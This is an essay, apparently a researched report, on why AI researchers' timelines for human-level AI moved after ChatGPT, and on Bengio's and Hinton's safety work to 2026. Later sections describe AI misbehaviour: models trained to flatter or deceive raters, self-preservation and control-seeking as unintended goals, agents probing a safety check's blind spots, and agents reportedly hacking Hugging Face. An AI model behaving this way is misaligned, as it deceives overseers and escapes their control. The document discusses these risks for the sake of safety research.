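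That gap is larger than the 13-year change between the surveys, but it cannot explain that change because Grace and colleagues used both wordings in both years and weighted them equally. They don't know which wording produces more accurate answers.

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years, and harder to excuse. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation, so the second milestone should not come decades after the first. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons:

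- Respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.
- They may have answered when companies would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.
- Only the question about tasks came with the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before forecasting the automation of every occupation, respondents had to consider four particular jobs and name one that would be among the last to go.

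The last possibility seems especially plausible because listing the obstacles to a project can make its deadline look optimistic. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own line of work, as among the last to be automated.

Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one also gave the later date, for occupations. He thinks the two questions are different wordings of one question and should count equally. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. If he is right, the well-known 2047 date for tasks is about 25 years too early as a summary of what researchers believed in 2023, although their forecasts had still moved much earlier since 2022.

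### Who answered

Only 17% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in 2022, and only 15% in 2023. If people worried about AI were more likely to reply, the answers would overstate how worried the field was.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), by Katja Grace, who led the survey, gives good reasons to think the effect was small. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave a median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment of 5%, the same as everyone else.

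Women responded to the survey at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than others did, and gave higher estimates of the risk. More replies from this group would have made the survey's forecasts earlier and its risk estimates higher.

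None of this rules out bias from missing the people who never opened the invitation, but a bias that stayed the same between 2022 and 2023 would not produce a 13-year change.

### Dates moved and fear did not

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that machines would be able to outperform people at every task, and to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

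| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | not given | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least 10% | not given | 48% | 38% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The combined forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, while the median estimate of the risk from AI stayed the same and the mean fell. A median can stay at a round number like 5% even when many people change their answers, but the lower mean makes a hidden rise in concern unlikely. Support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date hardly moved, but by only two points between 2022 and 2023.

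Researchers' timelines and their fears were therefore only loosely linked, partly because the question assumed that the machines would exist, so respondents could ignore the date. But anyone who shared Bengio's view that an earlier arrival leaves less time to learn how to control such systems should have become more worried. Either most respondents did not share that view, or something else reassured them, perhaps the attention governments began to give AI in 2023. Hinton and Bengio were unusual in becoming more worried as their timelines shortened.

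The exact figures aren't very reliable. Grace and colleagues also asked each person one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5% for the question about AI advances in general, and 10% for the one about people being unable to control AI. The second risk is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. People seem to find a disaster more probable when they are given a specific cause.

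### Later surveys

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". Other groups have since asked different people similar questions, using different definitions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from a regular panel in April and May 2026. The institute defined human-level AI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

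Oddly, a milestone without physical work got a later date in 2026 than the much harder "every task" got in 2023. Allowing for the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century pushes the 50% date back further, to roughly 2057. Requiring most of a panel to agree probably adds some delay. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower change than conference authors.

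Experts had also forecast dates around 2047 before 2023. In a 2012–2013 poll reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), they put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field, and that wording changes their results substantially. Differences between two surveys may therefore reflect who answered and how the questions were worded more than changes in opinion.

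Researchers may have become more cautious since 2023. In Grace and colleagues' survey that year, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions differed, so the size of any change is uncertain.

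### Forecasts that have come due

AI researchers had a reasonable record on specific tasks before ChatGPT. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's forecasts of narrow tasks and judged that ten milestones had been reached by March 2023, when the experts had expected nine. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and worse still if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. Their dates were therefore about right overall, though their forecasts were only modestly better than always answering 50%.

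It is too early to score most of the 2023 forecasts, but AI has reached some milestones earlier than predicted. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year.

| Task | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | by 2028 | Within reach of coding agents |
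| Download a language model and train it further without help | by 2028 | Within reach of coding agents |
| Produce a song that passes as a particular star's | by 2028 | Needs a blind listening test |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | about 2040 | Not yet |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | about 2045 | Done |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2050 | Done, with the Riemann hypothesis |

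The forecasts about programming look good, but those about mathematics were off by about two decades. A mathematician guided Claude's proof, so a strict scorer might not give the machine full credit, though the result is still far from what respondents expected. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could do either of the mathematical tasks. In 2025, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were split on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter gave it at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. If the answer is yes, forecasts of 81% and 30% would get Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.49.

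The panel's forecasts about software have come into doubt faster. METR, a research group, measures the longest software task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The same experts had forecast a 50% chance of a model reaching eight hours by 2030.

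Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI soon predicted that year's progress about as well as people who expected it much later, so success with near-term forecasts does not show whose timeline to believe. The errors about mathematics favour the shorter timelines, because respondents had expected it to be one of the last skills AI would acquire. The main forecasts cannot be scored yet. Hinton's and Bengio's ranges begin in 2028, and the survey's 10% chance by 2027 would be consistent with human-level AI not arriving by then.

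## Why minds changed at ChatGPT and not at GPT-3

The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues barely changed their predicted date for human-level AI between 2016 and mid-2022, even though OpenAI published GPT-3 in between. Over the next 14 months or so, they moved it 13 years earlier. This timing is odd because GPT-3 was the larger technical step. It had more than 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor and could do a new task after seeing a few examples. ChatGPT was a refined version of a model that paying developers had already used for months.

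Researchers may have changed their minds because the systems of 2022 and 2023 gave them evidence that GPT-3 had not. Many may instead have overlooked or discounted the evidence available in 2020 until they tried ChatGPT. Attention and social pressure may also have changed minds, since so many people were talking about AI and respected colleagues were alarmed. All three explanations can be true of one person, but they lead to different expectations.

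| Explanation | When minds should change | Reasons people should give | Who should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Soon after a measured gain in ability, so more at GPT-4 than at ChatGPT | Things that earlier systems could not do | Anyone who had expected less, including people who knew GPT-3 well |
| Late discovery | When a person first uses a good model, however old it is | Facts that were already public | People who had not used GPT-3 or had distrusted reports about it |
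| Attention and social pressure | When news coverage peaks or a respected colleague speaks out | Popularity, other people's alarm, or nothing specific | People close to those who have already changed, however much they know |

### What one observation is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of a reasonable update. A person who observes something should multiply the odds of a belief by the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the observation would be if the belief were true than if it were false:

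new odds = old odds × P(observation if true) / P(observation if false).

Suppose a researcher in 2020 gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, or odds of 1 to 9. She reads the GPT-3 paper and judges such results three times as likely if human-level AI is that close as if it isn't. Her odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

Two years later she uses the same model through a friendlier interface. A company could have built that interface whether human-level AI was ten years away or a hundred, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and she should stay at 25%. If she triples her odds again because the conversation felt like a revelation, she counts the same evidence twice and reaches 50%.

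A researcher who had never looked at GPT-3 can reasonably raise his estimate from 10% to 25% after an afternoon with ChatGPT. He then has the same estimate that a colleague who tried GPT-3 reached two years earlier.

Many people were probably somewhere in between. They had seen impressive samples of GPT-3's writing but suspected that enthusiasts had picked the best ones. If such a person gave those samples a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their belief would have risen to about 14% in 2020. Trying ChatGPT would supply the remaining factor of 2 and raise it to 25%, because they could now choose the questions themselves.

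Bengio's change was much bigger than any of these. If his forecast of 5 to 20 years "with 90% confidence" left 5% on each side, he was giving human-level AI a 95% chance within 20 years, or odds of 19 to 1. To get there from odds of 1 to 9, he would have needed evidence 171 times more likely if the belief were true than if it were false. That is nearly five separate pieces of evidence as strong as the example's. He had several to draw on, including his own unfinished research on reasoning. But the size of the jump suggests that "decades to centuries" was never a carefully worked-out forecast, or that his new range was too narrow.

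### What anyone could have known before November 2022

In May 2020, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word in a sentence after seeing its definition once. *Exploring Transformers in Natural Language Generation* (2021) recounts that people identified GPT-3's short news articles as machine-written only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters. On most tasks, performance improved fairly smoothly with size, and larger models often gained more from each example in the prompt. These trends were a reason to expect the next model to be more capable.

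The press covered GPT-3 when it came out. *The Verge* called it auto-complete but suggested that it might be "the first step" towards AGI, according to Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* *Generation Text*, a newsletter item from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, described testers "raving" about GPT-3's business memos, blog posts and computer code.

But few people could try GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) opened it as a private test in June 2020. By September its programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants and had admitted only "a very limited number of researchers". Developers outside the programme joined a waiting list, which OpenAI (2021) abolished on 18 November 2021 in the countries it served. By then more than 300 apps ran on GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*, so other people had been using it without necessarily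 knowing it.

Restricted access is therefore a good excuse for not trying GPT-3 in its first 17 months, but a poor one for the year before ChatGPT, when researchers in supported countries could simply sign up. Some researchers had other reasons not to study it. Sam Bowman told Quanta Magazine that colleagues frowned on papers about GPT-3 because it was a private product that researchers had to pay to use. They called such work "API science", after the interface that customers' programs use to reach a company's model. Anna Rogers thought that testing GPT-3 amounted to "product testing for free". These were fair objections to the research, but they also gave some of the people best placed to study GPT-3 a reason not to.

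GPT-3 was also easy to dismiss. Nazneen Rajani recalls that it said no when she asked whether women should be allowed to vote. It also tended to continue a question instead of answering it, but InstructGPT, which customers could use from January 2022, mostly fixed this. Jan Leike of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before its release. His colleague John Schulman said ChatGPT and the earlier models scored about the same on standard tests.

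Google had comparable systems. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, a version of Google's PaLM scored 70.7% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. The PaLM score was the best OpenAI could find from another company's language model that had no special training for the test.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

The clearest warning came from a forecasting contest that few people outside the field noticed. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set it up in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool.

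One test was MATH, a set of competition math problems that Steinhardt's group had released. The best score at the time was 6.9%. At least one person had told the group that the set was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the forecasts with the results.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
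| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

Forecasters had expected a score of just over 50% on MATH in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly bold. Google announced a score of 50.3% on the day the 2022 forecasts fell due, using Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text. If Google had published a day later, the 2022 forecasts would have looked much better, but the forecasters would have underestimated the speed of progress just as much.

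Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless. He had paid another group of forecasters with a good record about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and Minerva's result was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for that year. He also thought the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the professionals, since his own expectations were lower than theirs and he was more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. He had no recorded predictions from those colleagues to check this.

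Minerva was strong evidence, and it changed some people's forecasts immediately. In July 2022 Steinhardt published predictions for June 2023, and in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) he found that they had held up well. The MATH score reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The best score on the 57 subjects was GPT-4's 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. So four months before ChatGPT's release, someone who had followed these tests and learned from Minerva would have expected a score on the 57 subjects only a little below GPT-4's.

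Other forecasters learned more slowly. In a separate tournament that summer, superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although the record had already reached 50.3% or was about to. Some may have run out of time to revise their answers. The Hypermind forecasters had just badly underestimated scores on the 57 subjects, and their new forecasts were again far too low.

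No famous researcher announced a change of mind because of Minerva, and no newspaper asked whether it had changed their views. Hinton published his paper on brain-like computing five months later. If measured ability mattered most, some of the public reversals of 2023 should have come in the summer of 2022.

### What was new

ChatGPT's main novelty was that anyone could talk to it, and its makers were among the least impressed by this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told *Forbes* that "none of us were that enamored by it", in a passage reprinted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account that Willison quotes, but a million people used it within five days. We would expect this from late discovery, since the people who had used the models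 longest had the least left to discover.

GPT-4 was different, because it did measurably better than the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI published scores for both.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| American law school admission test | 149 (40th percentile) | 163 (88th percentile) |
| Biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 (31st–33rd percentile) | 87 (99th–100th percentile) |
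| Advanced school calculus (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| School mathematics word problems | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| Advanced school English literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10 mathematics competition (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

The gains were large but uneven. On the AMC 10, both models scored below the 37.5 points that a blank answer sheet earns. OpenAI had included some practice questions from the set of word problems in GPT-4's training text, which may have raised its score on that set. In a blind comparison of answers to 5,214 requests from real users, people preferred GPT-4's answers 70.2% of the time, so an ordinary user would have noticed the improvement, though not on every question.

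The bar exam result attracted the most attention. Three months earlier, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) had reported that an earlier model failed the multiple-choice half, trailing human candidates by about 17%, though it did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 passed easily. OpenAI gave no source for its claim that the score was around the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the claim to what was probably a chart from a February exam in Illinois, where most people who take the exam in February have failed it before. In 2021, for example, there were 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers.

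Among people taking the exam for the first time, the same score was at about the 62nd percentile. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score of 158 out of 200 but doubted the 140 that OpenAI reported for the written half, because of how OpenAI's collaborators graded the essays. He still called the improvement over GPT-3.5 "clearly an impressive leap". The correction matters much less to a forecaster, who needs to know how fast the scores are rising, than to someone hiring a lawyer.

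### The cases compared

The reasons researchers gave in 2022 and 2023 are a better guide to why they changed their minds than those they gave later, after seeing what happened next.

| Person | Reasons given at the time | Public before November 2022? | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Scores on MATH far above the forecasts | Yes, and he changed his forecasts in July 2022 | New evidence |
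| Hinton | Digital copies can pool what they learn; models know a great deal with few connections | Yes | Late discovery |
| Bengio | ChatGPT's command of language; GPT-4's better reasoning; his own research | Partly | Late discovery, then new evidence |
| Hofstadter | Nonsense had become rarer; models could now find analogies | Mostly not | New evidence, with some influence from Hinton |
| LeCun | No change, because ChatGPT's techniques were familiar | Yes | None needed for ChatGPT |

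Almost all of Hinton's reasons were old, and he reached his conclusion in February 2023, before GPT-4. That fits late discovery, in the sense that he put together facts he already knew. Attention may also have played a part. Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, that month, and people around him were suddenly arguing about language models. Those arguments could have led him to reconsider the question without giving him the answer, but he did not say whether they did.

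In his August 2023 essay, Bengio wrote that ChatGPT's mastery of language was "completely unexpected, for me and many others". But GPT-3 had already written articles that people could not tell from human ones, and customers had been using InstructGPT for ten months before ChatGPT came out. His surprise at GPT-4's reasoning is easier to justify, because GPT-4 failed 8% of the multi-step word problems in OpenAI's comparison, while GPT-3.5 failed 43%. However, Minerva had already shown that a language model could improve greatly at mathematics without a new design, and Bengio did not mention it.

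Hofstadter is the best example of someone who changed his mind because of new evidence. He had already tested GPT-3 himself in 2022, and by the following summer models could handle his absurd questions without a warning. Some of that improvement came from OpenAI's training in how to respond to people, since GPT-3 could already spot many such questions when a user warned it. But Hofstadter had judged GPT-3 by its answers without a warning, so the improvement looked to him like a new ability.

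LeCun knew the research as well as anyone, and ChatGPT did not change his mind, as late discovery would lead one to expect of a well-informed person. GPT-4 was a greater challenge to his position. He had claimed that more data and computation would not cure the faults of language models, and a model with apparently the same design had just become much better at reasoning tests. He could accept those gains and still expect them to run out. But he gave no sign that spring of being even slightly less sure, though evidence that is more likely if a belief is wrong should weaken that belief at least a little.

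Some natural language processing researchers got access to GPT-3 years before others, so comparing their reactions to ChatGPT is close to an experiment. Christopher Callison-Burch, who had early access, told Quanta Magazine that he did not predict ChatGPT but "was prepared for it" because he had been through the shock in 2020. Liam Dugan had also used GPT-3, and he recalls that showing it to people was like sharing a secret. GPT-3 astonished him, but two years later he still dismissed the believers in scaling, and he took them seriously only after ChatGPT. Both men were recalling these events in 2025, so their accounts are weaker evidence than Steinhardt's published forecasts.

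New evidence and late discovery together explain most of what people said in the better-documented cases. Neither explains as well why the forecasts of hundreds of anonymous researchers moved so far between the two surveys. Their predicted dates for specific tasks hardly changed, which suggests they were responding to a general impression that AI was progressing quickly. They could have got that impression from news coverage as easily as from test results.

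### Colleagues, signatures and reporters

Hinton and Bengio reached their conclusions separately, but Bengio then relied on Hinton's Cambridge lecture in his essay to explain why human-level AI would soon become superhuman. Hofstadter had watched an interview with Hinton before he spoke to Amy Jo Kim. It is reasonable to learn from a colleague's argument, but it means an outsider should not count these opinions as fully independent.

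Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is very dangerous, and that an expert is twice as likely to be alarmed if it is than if it isn't. Hinton's alarm raises the probability to 18%. Bengio's alarm raises it again, to 31%, if it is fully independent of Hinton's, but leaves it at 18% if he is only repeating Hinton. Bengio's alarm was partly independent, so the probability should be between the two. Later signatures on a joint statement add less and less.

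The pause letter and the extinction statement are poor evidence of changed minds. Stuart Russell signed both, but he had held his opinion for years. People can also sign a public letter to express opinions they had kept to themselves. More than a third of the natural language processing researchers surveyed in mid-2022 already thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe, so some of the public alarm in 2023 was probably not new. The same survey is evidence against a majority having privately believed in scaling, because respondents thought that belief was far more common than it was.

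News coverage affected who said what, and when. Emily Bender counted only five working days between January and June 2023 on which no journalist contacted her. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria had tried for years to interest people in the subject, and then lost count of the talks he gave on language models. Hinton answered when CBS News asked him in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, but few interviewers would have asked him that in 2020. The date of a public statement is therefore a late and unreliable sign of when the speaker began to believe it.

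### Motives for calm and for alarm

Bengio has said that wanting to think well of his work helped keep him calm. That motive was as strong in 2020 as in 2023, so it can explain why he set GPT-3 aside but not why he changed his mind when ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was harder to dismiss. A sceptic could say of GPT-3 that the samples were hand-picked, that it wrote nonsense, and that hardly anyone could check. Bengio could still find failures in ChatGPT, but they soon no longer seemed the most important thing about it.

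LeCun also had motives to stay calm about AI, since he worked for Meta, which built it, and had spent years on a rival approach. But he made the same arguments before ChatGPT as after it, so they cannot have come from Meta's sudden need to catch up or from the public alarm.

In 2023, people who warned that AI might end humanity began to get front-page interviews and invitations to speak to legislators, so a wish for attention fits the timing better than a wish for comfort. That motive is a weak explanation for Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind, because both were already famous and had to say that their life's work might be dangerous. It would be a stronger explanation for someone new to such attention. Bengio wrote that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his thinking, and he criticised both people who were certain of doom and people who dismissed the other side's fears as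 science fiction.

Researchers can also disagree about what to do without either side being biased. Bengio gives an example from the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%. He thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. A researcher who stayed quiet in 2023 may have changed their mind as much as one who signed every public warning about AI, but shared Fermi's idea of caution.

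### Why the cases are hard to judge

A handful of people cannot support a general claim about a profession. Several of the dates are also too close together to show what changed people's minds. In about two weeks of March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its letter, and press interest surged, so anyone who changed their mind in April could have been responding to any of these. Steinhardt's forecasts of July 2022 and Hinton's conclusion of February 2023 are more informative because they came before these events.

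Nearly all the reasons come from the researchers' own accounts. Someone persuaded by a conversation at dinner may sincerely remember being persuaded by a test result, since scientists are supposed to have reasons of that kind. Hindsight affects outsiders too. In 2026, GPT-3's importance is obvious and Minerva's steep rise looks like a clear signal. But a reader of the GPT-3 paper in 2020 would also have found tests on which the model did poorly, and could not have known which results would matter. Researchers who waited for more evidence were not necessarily careless.

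Researchers who changed their minds are also far easier to find. Suppose that 10 of 100 equally eminent researchers reversed their opinion in 2023, and that reporters interviewed eight of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. A newspaper reader would conclude that about half the field had changed their minds, when only one in ten had. Surveys avoid most of this distortion because they ask everybody the same questions, but Grace and colleagues recorded dates and probabilities, not why each person revised them.

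## What those who changed their minds did from 2023 to 2026

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton spent the next three years acting on the fears they had announced in 2023. Bengio gave up his research on making neural networks more capable, which he had pursued since the 1980s, and by 2026 he spent nearly all his time on AI safety and policy. Neither man risked his income or reputation. Bengio told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that changing direction is easier for established researchers, and that many of his students share his view of the danger but worry about their salaries and careers.

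### Testimony and the International AI Safety Report

On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. He named four things that governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match people's, how capable it is, and how much harm its actions can do. He asked for binding rules, more safety research and work on defences against rogue AI. That September the subcommittee's Democratic and Republican leaders proposed licences for developers of advanced AI, but Congress did not pass their plan.

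After the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Britain asked Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts wrote it, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises research for governments and does not recommend policies. The 2025 edition says that some researchers consider loss of control over AI implausible and others consider it likely.

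Bengio therefore put his name to a text much less alarming than his own speeches. That suggests he could separate his opinion from the state of the field, and it probably helped governments that did not share his fears to take part. But TIME reported that the United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition. Bengio now co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, according to Dakota Free Press' *Computer Scientists to Security Council* (2026).

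### How Scientist AI would work

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn (SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025)). Its main project is Scientist AI, a system that would estimate what is true instead of imitating or pleasing people.

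The design follows from Bengio's diagnosis of existing models, which he set out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* in September 2026. A language model first learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, so it picks up patterns such as self-preservation. Companies then train it by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high score more likely. Flattering or deceiving the people who give the scores can also earn a high score. Like Hinton, Bengio expects such training to produce models that seek control as a subgoal nobody gave them.

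Bengio wants to remove both sources of unwanted goals. He described the method to Wiblin, and it works roughly like this:

1. Engineers label the training text. They mark nearly all of it as something that somebody said, and mark a much smaller set of statements as facts. These are mainly theorems that a computer has checked and the recorded outputs of programs.
2. The network learns to explain why people said what they did. It forms hypotheses in ordinary language, including whether each claim is true, and gives them probabilities. Training favours simple hypotheses that fit all the data.
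3. Users phrase their questions in the form that the engineers reserved for facts. The network returns the probability that a statement is true and an estimate of how reliable that probability is.
4. Before an answer goes out, or before a separate AI agent acts, a program asks the same network how likely it is to cause harm. The program blocks it if the probability is above a limit that society has chosen, or if the estimate is too unreliable.
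5. Later, engineers could turn the network into an agent by asking which action would probably achieve the user's goal without causing harm.

If the training text contains a thousand posts claiming that the Earth is flat, a network that imitates text learns that people write such things. Scientist AI would have to infer what explains the posts. People who believe the Earth is flat would write them whatever its shape, so the posts are almost no evidence either way, while astronomical measurements are strong evidence that it is round.

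Bengio also insists that training must use only past data and never the consequences of a prediction. Researchers had long worried that a question-answering machine trained to predict the future accurately might lie to get more computing power, or try to make the world easier to predict. Bengio's extreme example is that a world without people would be very predictable. Training a system only to explain past data would not favour such a plan.

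He says he can prove that a system trained under these conditions has a vanishingly small chance of achieving a harmful goal that is hard to achieve, about as small as the chance that an untrained network with random connections would do it by luck. The proof covers only what the AI does of its own accord, not what happens if people remove the safety check or use the system to do harm.

### Objections to Scientist AI

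Early critics argued that a truthful predictor is easy to turn into an agent, since anyone can ask it which action would achieve a goal and then take that action. Bengio now accepts this and plans to do it himself, because companies want agents. He worries that a clever agent would search for cases that the safety check gets wrong, so he would train the agent and the check together in one network and avoid optimising the agent where the check is uncertain. This is a reasonable answer for developers who follow his method, but it doesn't stop others from copying the predictor and building an agent without the check.

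A second doubt is whether the method works outside mathematics and programming, since there are few indisputable facts about psychology or politics. Bengio says the labelled facts mainly teach the network the difference between "this is so" and "somebody said so", and that it can apply this distinction to any subject. If it cannot, it will give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which he considers honest but which could make the system useless. If the limit were a 1% chance of harm, and the network never gave an estimate below 5% for actions that involve people, the program would block all of them.

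Wiblin also asked why companies had not adopted the method if, as Bengio expects, it might produce more capable models. Bengio replied that companies did not really understand it because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already had. His explanation is plausible, but it also means that outsiders could not check the work behind his confidence in early 2026, just as they could not check the work behind his confidence about reasoning in 2023.

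The hardest problem is money. Bengio's proof applies only to models trained from the beginning under his rules. LawZero can afford to do this only for models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, which are too small to compete. It can also train a large existing model further, which is much cheaper, but the proof doesn't cover the result. Bengio estimates that a full-scale model trained under his rules would cost billions. He hopes the cheaper versions will be honest enough to persuade companies or governments to pay for the full-scale one.

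### Where LawZero's money came from

In August 2025 LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. In February 2026 the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation. On 16 September 2026 the two countries announced the resulting funding, which LawZero (2026) put at up to C$300 million (about US$216 million).

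That is about seven times what LawZero had at its launch, but at most about a thousandth of the leading companies' combined spending, which Wiblin put in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reported that LawZero had roughly 40 staff and might have 100 within a year.

### From optimism to an appeal to quit

Bengio's outlook changed again as this work advanced. He told Goldman in January 2026 that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem. He said his optimism had since risen "by a big margin", and he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. He admitted that few researchers who worry about catastrophe agreed with him.

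In April Bengio told Wiblin that the change came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work. He had also come to think a worldwide dictatorship, run by a small group with very powerful AI, was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. He proposed a treaty under which countries would build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. Wiblin objected that 20 governments could jointly oppress everyone else. Bengio answered that the group should start with democracies and grow, and conceded he could not guarantee success.

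In mid-September, two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Bengio told the news agency AFP that "we're losing control" (The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026)). He said at an event at the United Nations that if AI kept improving and nobody solved the problem of its goals, it was "almost certain" that some systems would get through people's defences (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026)).

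In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, he rejected AI companies' claim that they cannot slow down because they are in a race, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He called for licences and compulsory liability insurance for the developers of the most advanced AI, and for a shared system for reporting incidents. Developers would also have to show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to release.

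Two weeks later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he asked safety-minded staff to leave those companies. He acknowledged that insiders have more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with getting the next model ready to ship. He cited Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described colleagues who were resigned to the race and simply tried to make their own part of it safe. Bengio also wrote in the letter that he had "never been more confident" that AI could remain under human control.

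His optimism and his warnings are mostly compatible, because he is optimistic that safe AI is possible but alarmed that nobody may build it in time. The formula from his 2023 FAQ shows why a technical solution would not be enough to reassure him. Given a 50% chance of superhuman AI, a 50% chance that defences fail, and a 10% chance each of deliberate misuse and of unintended goals, the risk is nearly 5%. A perfect Scientist AI would remove the danger from unintended goals and cut the risk to 2.5% if every developer used it, but would not reduce the risk if nobody did.

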